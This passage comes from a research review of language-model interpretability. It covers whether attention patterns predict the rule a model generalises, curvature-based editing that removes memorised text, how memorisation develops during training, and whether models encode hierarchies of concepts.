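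Li and colleagues also found that making attention uniform lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, even though it had substantial effects on the test strings. The correlation between the two effects was 0.24. An experiment on familiar strings alone would have made the attention patterns look unimportant. They suggest that models contain backup mechanisms that compensate for the damage on familiar inputs but are unreliable elsewhere. The correlation may also be low partly because accuracy on familiar strings varied so little.

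### Two earlier warnings

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) had already used brackets to show how interpretations can mislead. They studied strings with several kinds of bracket, where "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. The obvious method is to look back to the most recent bracket still open, and earlier work had reported attention heads that seemed to do this.

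Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can generate such strings at any length with uniform attention, and models they trained with uniform attention were over 99% accurate. With ordinary training, models from 40 random starts had attention patterns that differed from one another almost as much as random patterns do (average distance 2.20, compared with 2.85). Failing to find an interpretable head is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the rule, which may explain the nesting models in which Li and colleagues found no hierarchical head.

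Wen and colleagues object to inspecting one component at a time and found a more useful measure by considering how the layers work together. A matched pair of brackets does not affect what can come next, so the pair's two contributions to the second layer's attention output should cancel. Models in which these contributions cancelled more completely were more accurate on strings about 16 times as long as those in training. Training models to make the contributions cancel also improved accuracy on these longer strings.

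Simplifying a model to study it can also be misleading. To understand an attention head, researchers often reduce its keys and queries to the few dimensions along which they vary most. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model simplified this way still behaves like the original. They trained two-layer transformers on strings with 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to ten deep.

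When Friedman and colleagues reduced the second layer's keys and queries to four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket structures. On new structures the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. A researcher who studied the simplified version would have underestimated the model. They would have overestimated it with another simplification, in which the head attended only to its highest-scoring token, because that version did slightly better than the original on strings nested more deeply than any in training.

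They found a similar problem in models trained on Java code. After they simplified one attention head that seemed to copy repeated names, the model matched the original's predictions for 75% of those names in Java and for as few as 61% in other programming languages.

The dimensions that vary most aren't necessarily the ones a model needs for difficult cases. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives a small example in which a network computes an easy feature and a hard one. With only two dimensions kept, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one was at chance with fewer than four.

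### Does an explanation have to identify causes?

Li and colleagues argue that an interpretation is good enough if it predicts what a model will do on unseen inputs, even if the structure it describes doesn't cause the behaviour. They call this an instrumentalist position, after the view in philosophy of science that theories are tools for prediction. They compare their method to genetic studies that link red hair with response to painkillers. Such a link can help a doctor who doesn't know the mechanism.

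Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, defend a stricter standard, under which evidence for a weaker claim doesn't establish a stronger one. They distinguish three kinds of claim, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as an example. The weakest is that some activations are correlated with refusal. A stronger claim is that changing those activations changes how often the model refuses. The strongest is that a specific change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it answered.

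By this standard, hierarchical heads on familiar strings are correlated with the nesting rule, and Li and colleagues claim only that correlation. The disagreement is about when a prediction will continue to hold. Joshi and colleagues argue that causal analysis can show when a successful proxy will generalise. For example, a doctor who knew why red hair and painkillers are linked could say whether the link should also hold for people who dye their hair.

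Li and colleagues reply that causal findings often fail to transfer too, and their ablations are an example. Interventions also don't always identify a single mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that many incompatible circuits can remain even after researchers keep only those that are small and reproduce the model's behaviour.

The best evidence for the causal side comes from Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They predicted the correctness of individual answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct, a far larger model than any Li and colleagues trained. One of their five tasks uses prompts like the one about Juana, Kristi and the mango, where the model has to record whether the giver is named first or second.

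Huang and colleagues first used interchange interventions on ordinary prompts to find the activations that carry this record. Given a new prompt, they copied those activations into *k* ordinary prompts, one at a time, and checked whether the answer changed as the record requires:

score = (number of prompts with the required answer) / *k*

If the giver in the new prompt is the second person named, the model should respond to each altered prompt with the name of the person named first in that altered prompt. If it does so for nine out of ten, the score is 0.9. A low score suggests that the model didn't compute the record properly for the new prompt, so its answer is probably wrong. This method is called counterfactual simulation.

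They compared it with the model's confidence, meaning the probability that it gave to its own output, and with an ordinary probe trained to separate right answers from wrong ones. These are some of the results on unfamiliar prompts, where the numbers are the probability of ranking a correct answer above an incorrect one:

| Task and change | Confidence | Probe at last token | Counterfactual simulation |
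|---|---|---|---|
| Is the price within a range? (new currency format) | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Who received the object? (new language) | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts (new examples in the prompt) | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple-choice exams (distracting text) | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of ten such tests. The probe had scored 0.96 on the price task with the familiar currency format, so it had learned something that predicted correct answers only under those conditions.

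This comparison changes both the activations and the method of using them. Huang and colleagues also trained the same kind of probe on the activations that carry the causal variable, which isolates the effect of choosing those activations. That probe did better than the last-token probe in six of the ten tests and almost the same in the other four. Causal activations therefore help, but much of the advantage in the price task came from the simulation method, since the causal probe scored only 0.69 there.

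Some activations in early layers had a large causal effect on the answer but were poor predictors of whether it was right. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to make a mistake.

The two studies are compatible because they predict different things. Li and colleagues predicted which rule each of many models follows, while Huang and colleagues predicted which of a single model's answers are right. Prediction on unfamiliar inputs is a good test of either kind of explanation. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) proposes a demanding version with new inputs that preserve the supposed mechanism but break the competing shortcuts. An explanation that passes this test is useful even if it is unclear whether it is causal. But finding a correlation between heads and rules requires many comparable models, while causal experiments can be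 done on one.

### Obstacles in large models

That requirement is the main obstacle to using Li and colleagues' method on a leading language model. They needed hundreds of models with the same training data and different behaviour, and a developer can't afford to train a large model hundreds of times. A developer could use small models instead, but the predictions became less accurate even when only depth and weight decay changed. Li and colleagues also expect individual attention heads to matter less in larger models. Finally, they knew both candidate rules in advance, whereas nobody has a list of the rules a large model might apply to an unfamiliar request.

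Causal methods have a similar limit because they need a proposed algorithm for each task. The exam questions range from law to algebra, and the only algorithm Huang and colleagues could propose for them concerned the multiple-choice format. On these questions, the causal methods had only a small advantage over the model's own confidence.

General-purpose tools, which don't require a proposed algorithm, have not yet solved this problem. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict whether a particular edit to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. Some agents saw only a transcript, and others could also use one of three tools that describe the model's activations. None of the tools improved the predictions. Their output usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never showed whether that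 part caused the behaviour. Most of the behaviours were fairly simple, so the tools may have had little to add to the transcript.

A new competition tests prediction on harder problems. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) ask entrants to predict whether a model that solves an olympiad mathematics problem will still succeed on altered versions of it. In their own trials with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, a probe reached 58% accuracy (±7.5 points) and a classifier that used the model's uncertainty while it reasoned reached 69% (±10 points), compared with 50% for guessing.

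A high score in this competition might not come from understanding a model's internals. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) compared pairs of models on the same official problems and found that their labels agreed in all 20 cases among four open models, meaning that either both models coped with the alterations or neither did. An entrant could therefore do well by judging which problems are fragile, for example from how long some other model takes to solve them. To test whether internals reveal a model's own rule, the organisers would need problems where several models solve the original but differ on the altered versions, as the small transformers differed on strings like "())(".

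## Whether memorised text can be removed while other abilities remain

Removing memorised text from a model is another way to find out how the model stores it. If an edit to the weights stops a model from reciting passages but leaves its grammar and reasoning intact, recitation must depend at least partly on weights that the other abilities don't need. If every edit damages both, that would support the view that abstraction and memorisation can't be cleanly separated. Merullo and colleagues used the curvature of the model's loss to develop an edit that stops most recitation but does moderate damage to other abilities.

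### Curvature for one passage and for many

The loss is a number that is high when a model predicts a text badly. A direction, in this context, is a pattern of changes to many weights at once. Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move along a direction. Close to the values where training has settled,

increase in loss ≈ ½ × curvature × (size of the change)²

Earlier research had found high curvature around memorised examples, because a small change to the weights that store an example can ruin the model's recall of it. Merullo and colleagues argue that the pattern reverses when curvature is averaged over many passages. Each memorised passage depends on its own weight directions, which hardly affect other text, so their curvature shrinks in the average. Directions that most text uses keep their curvature because they matter moderately to every passage.

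Suppose a model processes 100 passages using two directions. Every passage uses the first direction, and only one, which the model has memorised, also uses the second.

| | Curvature for the memorised passage | Curvature for each other passage | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared direction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Memorised direction | 20 | 0 | 0.2 |

The loss on the memorised passage is 20 times as curved along the second direction as along the first, but the average loss over all 100 passages is only a fifth as curved. Moving the weights by 0.5 along the first direction raises the loss on every passage by 0.125. The same move along the second raises the loss on the memorised passage by 2.5 and leaves the other 99 unchanged. Removing the directions that are flattest on average should therefore remove recitation first.

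The example also suggests a limit, because average curvature depends on how much text uses a direction, not on whether the direction stores a rule or a string of words. If 20 of the 100 passages were copies of the memorised one, its direction would have an average curvature of 4 and would survive the edit. The direction for a grammatical rule used in only one sentence in a thousand could be as flat as the direction for a memorised passage.

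### Choosing which components to keep

A single weight matrix in a large model has tens of millions of weights, and an exact calculation of its curvature would need a number for every pair of them. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which needs only two much smaller tables:

curvature ≈ *G* ⊗ *A*, where *G* = average of *gg*ᵀ and *A* = average of *aa*ᵀ

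For each token, *a* lists the numbers that enter the matrix, and *g* lists the slope of the loss with respect to each output. *A* records which inputs tend to be large together, and *G* records which outputs tend to affect the loss together. The symbol ⊗ again means multiplying every entry on its left by every entry on its right. The researchers computed both tables from about 20 million tokens of text.

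They then split *A* into input directions *v*ⱼ with strengths μⱼ, and *G* into output directions *u*ᵢ with strengths λᵢ. Each pair of an output and an input direction gives one component of the weight matrix *W*, and the components add up to the whole:

*W* = Σ *C*ᵢⱼ *u*ᵢ*v*ⱼᵀ

The curvature of a component is λᵢ × μⱼ. The editing rule ranks the components by curvature, keeps them from the top until they make up a chosen share of the total, and sets *C*ᵢⱼ to zero for the rest. For example, suppose that λ is 4 and 1, μ is 3 and 1, and the chosen share is 60%:

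| Component | Curvature | Running share | *C* before | *C* after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *u*₁, *v*₁ | 12 | 60% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *u*₁, *v*₂ | 4 | 80% | 0.2 | 0 |
| *u*₂, *v*₁ | 3 | 95% | 0.9 | 0 |
| *u*₂, *v*₂ | 1 | 100% | 0.3 | 0 |

The rule removes the third component even though it has the largest coefficient, because changing it has little effect on the average loss.

Merullo and colleagues edited two of the three matrices in the MLP blocks of layers 23 to 25 in OLMo 2 7B and kept 60% of the curvature. Computing the curvature doesn't require a list of memorised passages, but they used one to choose the layers and the 60% threshold.

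### How much recitation the edit stops

The researchers tested the edit on two sets of text that the model had memorised. One set came from its training data. The other consisted of 512 historical quotations that were not used to choose the edit, and the model had to supply the last eight tokens of each. Perplexity measures prediction error on ordinary text, so lower is better. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among.

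| Model | Training text recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| K-FAC edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Weakest components removed | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

BalancedSubnet, an earlier method, is given examples of text to forget and text to keep, and learns from them which individual weights to switch off. It worked on passages like its examples, but much less well on the quotations. The K-FAC result on quotations suggests that memorised texts have something in common inside the model that isn't limited to the passages in any one list.

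Curvature may not be essential to this success. The edit in the third row uses singular value decomposition to remove the components that contribute least to a weight matrix, and it requires no text. It did about as well as the K-FAC edit on the 7-billion-weight model. On a version with 1 billion weights, the K-FAC edit did better, leaving 27.7% of quotations intact compared with 39.6% for the other edit.

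Exact recitation can also understate how much memorised text remains. If a model predicted each token correctly 93% of the time and its errors were independent, it would recite 48 tokens without a mistake only about 3% of the time. The edit did more than introduce an occasional mistake, since only 8.8% of the edited model's continuations of training text matched at least three quarters of the original. But a model continues from its own output, so one early error can make later tokens wrong too. A better test would supply the correct preceding text at every step and count how many tokens the model still predicts correctly.

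The edited model still continued some famous text correctly, including the preamble to the US Constitution, but its version of the first line of *Harry Potter* wrongly put the Dursleys' house in London. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have erased anything completely, and they expect that further training could bring memorised text back.

### From recitation to logic

The edited model kept very different shares of its original accuracy on different kinds of task:

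| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning without arithmetic | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Questions about facts from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recitation | 3–16% |

The effect on factual recall was as expected from the toy example. The edit barely changed accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, but reduced accuracy on companies' chief executives by 78%.

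Merullo and colleagues describe the results as a spectrum from memorisation to reasoning. The results rule out a simple division of tasks into those that need memory and those that need reasoning, but they don't show that the components form a spectrum, because a single task can use several components. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original, including 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. If planning used only widely shared components and calculation used only narrow ones, accuracy on word problems would still drop by an intermediate amount. The curvature ranking also doesn't settle whether the components form a spectrum or two distinct kinds, since it orders them without marking a boundary.

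Arithmetic also shows that "flat" doesn't necessarily mean "memorised". The model may have memorised many sums, or it may use a precise procedure that ordinary text rarely requires. The network that learned to add on a 113-hour clock used such a procedure. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which explanation is right.

The apparent gains in logic should also be interpreted cautiously. Accuracy on true-or-false expressions rose from 76.4% to 81.2% after the edit. But in the published example of an improvement, both the original and edited models wrongly evaluate "False or not (True)" as true. The edited model reaches the right answer only because it then joins this result to the last term with "and", whereas the original used "or".

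These experiments did not target syntax. In the closest test, the model had to choose which of two sentences had its adjectives in the right order. Its accuracy fell from 77.2% before the edit to 72.8% after it, compared with 50% for guessing. The model scored 0% on closing nested brackets both before and after the edit, so that result is uninformative. To find out whether hierarchical rules survive, researchers could test the edited model on BLiMP and on nonsense sentences with several attractors. They would also need a control with an equal rise in perplexity, like the one Kong and colleagues used, to rule out general damage. Rare constructions would be the hardest case for the K-FAC edit, for the reason given in the toy example.

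### When memorised and useful directions mix

Later experiments with exact curvature suggest that this worry about rare but useful knowledge is realistic. In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) trained a small image classifier on ordinary photographs and 500 images of random noise with random labels. The network could learn the noise images only by memorising them. When the researchers kept only the 45 most curved directions in the first layer, accuracy on photographs was close to its maximum, but accuracy on the noise images was below 30%. In the last layer, however, the two accuracies rose together as more directions were kept, and no cut-off separated them.

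The text or images used to measure curvature also matter. In a second experiment, a tenth of the photographs were mislabelled. When Bernstein and colleagues measured curvature on only the correctly labelled photographs, one of the later layers separated real from memorised labels well, but it did so less well when they included the mislabelled ones. A clean sample is harder to obtain for a language model because its training text contains many unmarked duplicates.

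They also worked out a simple linear model in which some inputs carry real information and *d* others are random codes that happen to identify individual examples. If *n* is the number of examples and *r* the number of informative inputs, an informative input becomes hard to tell from the random ones when

its variance < 1 + √(*d* / (*n* − *r*))

With *d* = 100 and *n* − *r* = 400, the threshold is 1.5. An informative input with a variance of 1.2 would fall below it, so removing the weakest directions would remove useful information along with the memorised labels. When few labels were wrong, it was best to remove nothing.

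Removing memorisation can still help when it is harmful. Bernstein and colleagues trained a small transformer to infer numerical rules from examples in its prompt, and it became worse at new rules as it memorised the ones in training. Removing the flattest directions from one MLP block recovered about half of the lost performance on new rules. The same edit to an attention block made everything worse.

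### How much of a recited passage is memorised

*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024) provides evidence that recitation draws on general language ability. The researchers continued training two copies of the same Pythia model on nearly identical text. One copy also saw a set of new passages repeatedly, until it could recite parts of them. The other copy never saw these passages but correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens that the first copy recited, so predicting those tokens did not require memorisation.

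For the remaining tokens, Huang and colleagues patched activations from the copy that had memorised the passages into the copy that had not. Patching a single layer could make the second copy produce the next one or two memorised tokens, but almost never four. In most layers, more than half of the successful patches still worked when the second copy processed the patched activations with its own attention or MLP weights. When reciting the passages, the first copy evidently relied on much of what both copies had learned from ordinary text.

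Reproducing memorised text appears to rely partly on a model's grammatical abilities. When the researchers disrupted the activations at the beginning of a passage, many later tokens stayed the same. These tokens often depended on nearby words instead, as a verb's object depends on the verb, or a closing parenthesis on the opening one. Better-trained models also memorised longer passages, and ordinary text was usually easier to memorise than the same tokens in random order.

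Huang and colleagues concluded that it would be very difficult to remove memorised text without damaging a model. Tests of the removal methods available at the time supported this conclusion. Two methods seemed to leave a small model able to recite only 22% of the target passages in full, but the figure rose to 56% when the researchers varied the prompts slightly. The K-FAC edit was more robust when Merullo and colleagues shifted where the prompts began or ended, although the average length of matching text still rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens.

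The two sets of results are compatible if grammar doesn't depend much on memorised text, even though recitation depends on grammar. A model reciting a passage may use grammar to fill in the predictable words and stored details for the rest. An edit could then stop recitation by removing only the details that general language ability can't supply, while damage to grammar should also harm recitation.

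Memorised passages differ in how much stored detail a model needs to reproduce them. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) proposes three categories of memorised text. A model recites text that appears many times in its training data, such as a software licence. It reconstructs predictable text, such as a list that counts upwards, by continuing the pattern. It recollects other text that it has seen only rarely. Studies that use these categories set the boundary between "rarely" and "many times" at five copies.

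Dentan and colleagues tested whether these categories match differences inside Pythia models. They trained a classifier to identify a passage's category from the model's attention weights. On a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, it scored only 64.7% on its worst category. They then compared 54 ways of sorting passages, and the best had three groups: passages that were not memorised, passages the model could largely guess from the prefix, and passages it had to recall. With these groups, the classifier's lowest score was 89.0%. Three groups are easier to tell apart than four, but the new scheme still scored much better after they adjusted for this.

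They concluded that text seen only a few times has no recall mechanism of its own. The classifier's score at telling guessing from recall is less surprising than it looks. They defined guessing largely by overlap between the prefix and its continuation, and such repetition produces visible diagonal lines in the attention weights, which gave the classifier an easy clue. The classifier relied on the lower layers for guessed passages and the last layers for recalled ones, so a good test would be to disable each set of layers in turn and see whether only the corresponding kind of recitation fails.

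### Measuring memorisation against what a model could have learned

A stricter way to exclude guessing is to ask how well the model would have predicted a passage without ever training on it. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, define a measure that does this:

memorisation of *s* = (lowest loss on *s* without training on it − loss on *s* after training on it) / lowest loss on *s* without training on it

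If a model's lowest loss on a string is 0.8 when the string is left out of training, and the loss reaches 0.6 when the string is included, the memorisation score is (0.8 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.25. If the loss stays at or above 0.8 when the string is included, the string counts as not memorised, even if the model can reproduce it.

They applied the measure to strings from artificial languages with nested rules. A grammar specifies exactly which strings are possible and how likely each one is, so there is no uncertainty about what general knowledge could explain. In the main experiments, they trained Mistral 7B on the strings repeatedly. When the model predicted new strings best, it had memorised nearly all the training strings in a varied language and a sizeable share in a more repetitive one. A conventional measure, which counted any string with a loss below 0.2 as memorised, gave almost the opposite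 result, with no memorisation in the varied language and nearly complete memorisation in the repetitive one.

The two measures also moved in opposite directions as the training set grew. More strings passed the conventional threshold, but memorisation by the new measure fell because the model had become better at predicting strings it hadn't seen. Much of the apparent memorisation in a fluent model may therefore be knowledge of the language.

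Ghosh and colleagues conclude that some memorisation is unavoidable when a model learns a language as well as it can. They base this on the training methods they tried and don't prove that it holds for every method. They also count a training string as memorised if the model predicts it even slightly better than a comparable new string, which is much weaker evidence of memorisation than reciting a passage. They did reduce memorisation during training by temporarily dropping strings that the model already predicted well, usually without making it worse on new ones. Their conclusion is only about learning, so an engineer might still be able to remove the memorised part afterwards.

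### How memorisation develops alongside grammar

In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (September 2026) traced memorisation through checkpoints saved during the training of Pythia models. They compared recited and recollected passages with passages that had a similar number of copies in the training data but that the final model could not reproduce. They left out code and repetitive text, which a model could mostly guess.

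In Pythia-1B, the loss on recited passages diverged from the loss on the comparison groups within 256 training steps, and the loss on recollected passages did so within 1,000. By step 10,000, the model correctly predicted more than 80% of the tokens in the memorised passages, almost twice the share in the comparison groups. Its scores on BLiMP, a test of grammar, first levelled off around the same step. Memorisation and basic grammar therefore developed together, which makes sense if a model needs general language ability to recite.

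To see what preserves or erases a passage, Eichin and colleagues calculated how each training update changes the loss on it:

change in loss = −(sensitivity of the passage) × (size of the update) × (alignment)

Alignment is 1 if the update moves the weights in exactly the direction that helps with the passage, 0 if it has no effect on the passage, and −1 if it moves them in the opposite direction. Updates from other training text had negative alignment with recited passages, so they kept weakening the model's memory of those passages, and only repetition maintained it. For recollected passages, the average alignment was close to zero. This may be why a few copies were enough for the model to memorise them, and it also suggests they would be easier to remove without harming anything else.

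Eichin and colleagues then set selected weights to zero. Removing less than 0.01% of Pythia-1B's internal weights stopped nearly all exact recitation of the test passages and raised the loss on the comparison passages by less than 0.1. In models with up to a billion weights, disabling a single attention head could be enough. However, they chose the weights using the same passages they tested, whereas Merullo and colleagues also tested quotations they had not used. Eichin and colleagues also didn't run BLiMP on the edited models, so the effect on grammar is unknown.

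The studies also disagree on where memorised text is stored. Eichin and colleagues traced most of the learning to the lowest layers, Dentan and colleagues linked recall to the last ones, and Merullo and colleagues got their best results from layers 23 to 25 of 32. This may be partly because recitation is a chain of predictions, which an edit can break at any of several points. Eichin and colleagues also found that 10% to 20% of passages listed as memorised failed the exact-match test on their own computers, apparently because of tiny numerical differences. An edit that stops exact recitation may therefore act on a weak point in the process rather than on the place where the text is stored.

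### Two attempts to separate recall from reasoning

Other researchers have looked for a separation in activations instead of weights. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, collected questions that mostly require reasoning and questions that mostly require remembered facts. They averaged the activations at the last token of each question and subtracted one average from the other:

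*r* = average for reasoning questions − average for memory questions

In four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, this direction separated the two groups across several subjects and languages. The separation was gradual, and a question's position along the direction correlated strongly with GPT-4o's rating of how much reasoning the question needed (0.84 in Llama 3 8B). Programming problems, which need both reasoning and remembered facts, fell near the middle.

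Adding a multiple of *r* to a model's activations pushes it towards the reasoning end, and subtracting one pushes it towards the memory end. In Gemma 2 9B, adding raised accuracy on one set of reasoning questions from 29.2% to 44.7%, and subtracting raised accuracy on memory questions from 37.5% to 50.1%. Many of the other gains were only one or two percentage points. The direction clearly affects the answers, but it might represent the type of question without being part of the mechanism that answers it. Hong and colleagues use "memorisation" to mean poor performance on altered versions of familiar problems, so their result doesn't directly concern recited text.

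In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) disabled either the components of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct most active on recall questions or those most active on reasoning questions. Disabling the recall components lowered recall accuracy by 15% and reasoning accuracy by 2%. Disabling the reasoning components lowered recall accuracy by 3% and reasoning accuracy by 14%. Disabling the same number of random components lowered each by 2%.

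Separate mechanisms should produce this two-way pattern, but the test used 30 questions of each type, so each of the larger drops amounts to about four or five questions. Fartale and colleagues also report that early layers handle recall and later layers handle reasoning in three families of models. The experiments they describe used only the Qwen model, and their list of consistently specialised layers doesn't fit the claim, because it assigns layers 1, 2 and 18 to reasoning and 15 others, including 17, 19 and 25, to recall.

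The methods also give conflicting results about what counts as reasoning. School mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark fall at the reasoning end of the direction that Hong and colleagues found. But the K-FAC edit reduced GSM8K accuracy from 67.5% to 44.7%, a larger proportional loss than on questions about remembered facts.

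## Whether models represent hierarchies of meaning or only word associations

A model that correctly says a corgi is an animal may have stored that fact, worked it out from a hierarchy in which corgis are dogs and dogs are animals, or relied on how often the words occur together. Association alone would be enough to answer most questions about familiar categories. Researchers have looked for a hierarchy in how models arrange words internally. They have also invented properties and tested which things a model applies them to.

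### Broad categories at right angles to finer distinctions

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) studied the last step of a model's computation, where the model scores every token it can produce. The model stores a list of numbers for each token, called an unembedding vector. To score a token, it multiplies each number in that vector by the corresponding number in its final activations and adds up the results.

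Suppose a vector represents "animal". Adding it to the final activations should make every animal word more likely, but it shouldn't make "dog" more likely relative to "robin". If it did, it would represent something narrower than "animal". Park and colleagues proved that vectors that meet this standard exactly must satisfy

animal · (mammal − animal) = 0

animal · (bird − mammal) = 0

A product of zero means that two vectors are at right angles, so the direction for the broad category is at right angles to the directions that distinguish its members. In a small example with one mammal and one bird, "dog" is (1, 1), "robin" is (1, −1) and "oak" is (0, 0). The vector for mammals is then (1, 1), the one for birds is (1, −1), and the one for animals is their average, (1, 0). The difference between mammals and animals is (0, 1), and (1, 0) · (0, 1) = 0. Adding (1, 0) to the activations raises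 the scores of "dog" and "robin" by 1 each and leaves "oak" unchanged. If the animal vector were (1, 0.5), it would raise "dog" by 1.5 and "robin" by 0.5.

Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2B with 593 noun categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They first "whitened" the unembedding vectors, centring and rescaling them so that they varied equally in every direction. The vector for a broad category was then nearly perpendicular to the difference between that vector and the one for a narrower category within it. Results for Llama 3 8B were similar.

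They also added the direction from "plant" to "animal" to the final activations. This changed the log odds between plant and animal words by 5.13 on average, and between mammal and reptile words by only −0.06. Many individual mammal and reptile pairs did shift, though, as the standard deviation was 1.22. The size of each shift follows directly from the unembedding vectors and doesn't depend on the prompt, so the test shows how those vectors are arranged, not how the model reasons about animals.

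### Right angles without a hierarchy

The same arithmetic works for nonsense categories. If "spanner" and "Tuesday" had the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), their average would still be at right angles to the difference between that average and either word's vector. This happens whenever the members' vectors have equal lengths and are at right angles to each other. Gemma 2B's vectors have 2,048 dimensions, and two random vectors with that many dimensions are typically almost at right angles, with a cosine of about 0.02 (zero is an exact right angle). Whitening pushes vectors further apart.

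*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2024) makes this objection and supports it with experiments in which the pattern also appeared for made-up categories of around 100 unrelated objects each, and for animal categories when the unembedding vectors were random.

As a control in a later version of the paper, Park and colleagues shuffled the vectors among the words, which destroys any connection with meaning. The right angles remained, because every mammal word is also an animal word and so contributes to both averages. They then estimated each category's vector from its own random 70% of words, so that some mammal words no longer counted towards the animal vector. The right angles remained with the real vectors but disappeared with the shuffled ones (the cosine was about −0.2), because the omitted words' shuffled vectors had nothing in common with the rest.

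*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the criticism, presented "sadness" and "joy" as opposites that fit the pattern. A member of Park's team also replied to this version, pointing out that its plot had not used a vector for "joy". When one was included, the cosine between the "sadness" vector and the difference between the two vectors was 0.68, far from the 0 of a right angle.

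The critics were right about the original evidence, and the 70% control addresses their objection. However, the control shows only that words in the same category have similar vectors, which word association would also produce.

### A hierarchy from word counts

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, show how association could produce the whole pattern. They measure how strongly two words *i* and *j* are associated with

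*M* = (*P*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ) / ½(*P*ᵢⱼ + *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ)

where *P*ᵢⱼ is the probability of finding both words close together, and *P*ᵢ and *P*ⱼ are their separate frequencies. *M* is zero if the words meet only as often as chance predicts. On average, it falls roughly exponentially with the number of links between the words in WordNet. In their example of a tree of organisms, each extra link reduces it by about 70%.

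They proved that if *M* depends only on this distance, word vectors built from it form a hierarchy. Leaving aside directions that reflect only a word's level in the tree, the vectors vary most between the broadest branches and less between finer ones. The fitted curve for organisms gives 1.967 for a word with itself, 0.166 for "flower" and "tree" (two links apart) and 0.014 for "flower" and "bird" (four links). For the four words "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish", the variation along two of the splits is

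plants versus animals: 1.967 + 0.166 − 2 × 0.014 = 2.105

flower versus tree: 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.801

Nava and Wyart found this arrangement in Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors and in those of word2vec, an older method that learns word vectors only from which words occur near each other. Both sets of vectors matched the prediction much better than they did with shuffled word labels. Artificial vectors made from the fitted curve also reproduced the nearly right angles that Park and colleagues found.

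That last result is less independent than it seems, because the curve takes WordNet distances as its input. It shows what would follow if word association matched the hierarchy perfectly. The word2vec result is more persuasive because it uses real counts. Together, the two results make the geometry of unembedding vectors poor evidence for a mechanism devoted to hierarchy.

They don't show that models have only associations. A model can learn the hierarchy from the statistics of text if it is present there. The source of a representation doesn't determine how the model uses it, so researchers have to examine earlier layers and the model's inferences to find that out.

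### Parent categories in the middle layers

Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied activations in the middle layers of two Llama 3 and two Qwen3 models. They used hierarchies from five domains: locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. For each domain and level, they fitted a linear map from the activations for a child concept in one layer to those for its parent in a later layer:

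parent ≈ *W* × child + *b*

Running the map backwards from "Japan" gives a direction in the earlier layer for "part of Japan". The researchers checked whether the activations for "Tokyo" pointed most strongly in that direction. They also subtracted that direction from the activations, added the one for another country, and checked whether the model then ranked that country above Japan. For locations, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa, using only relations that the model already got right.

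| Model | Correct parent identified | Model switched to the new parent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 56% |
| Qwen3 8B | 81% | 47% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 35% |

A map fitted on one domain often identified parents in another, but its directions seldom changed the model's answers there. Sakata and colleagues conclude that each domain has its own subspace, or set of directions, that affects the output.

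They also conclude that these subspaces are organised in similar ways. They use persistent homology, which draws a growing ball around each point and records when the balls join into clusters and loops. By this measure, the average distance between pairs of the five domains was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a domain and a set of points with no hierarchy. But most of the comparison sets were raw activations for random nouns, whereas the domain points had been passed through the fitted maps, averaged and rescaled. Some of the similarity between domains may come from this processing.

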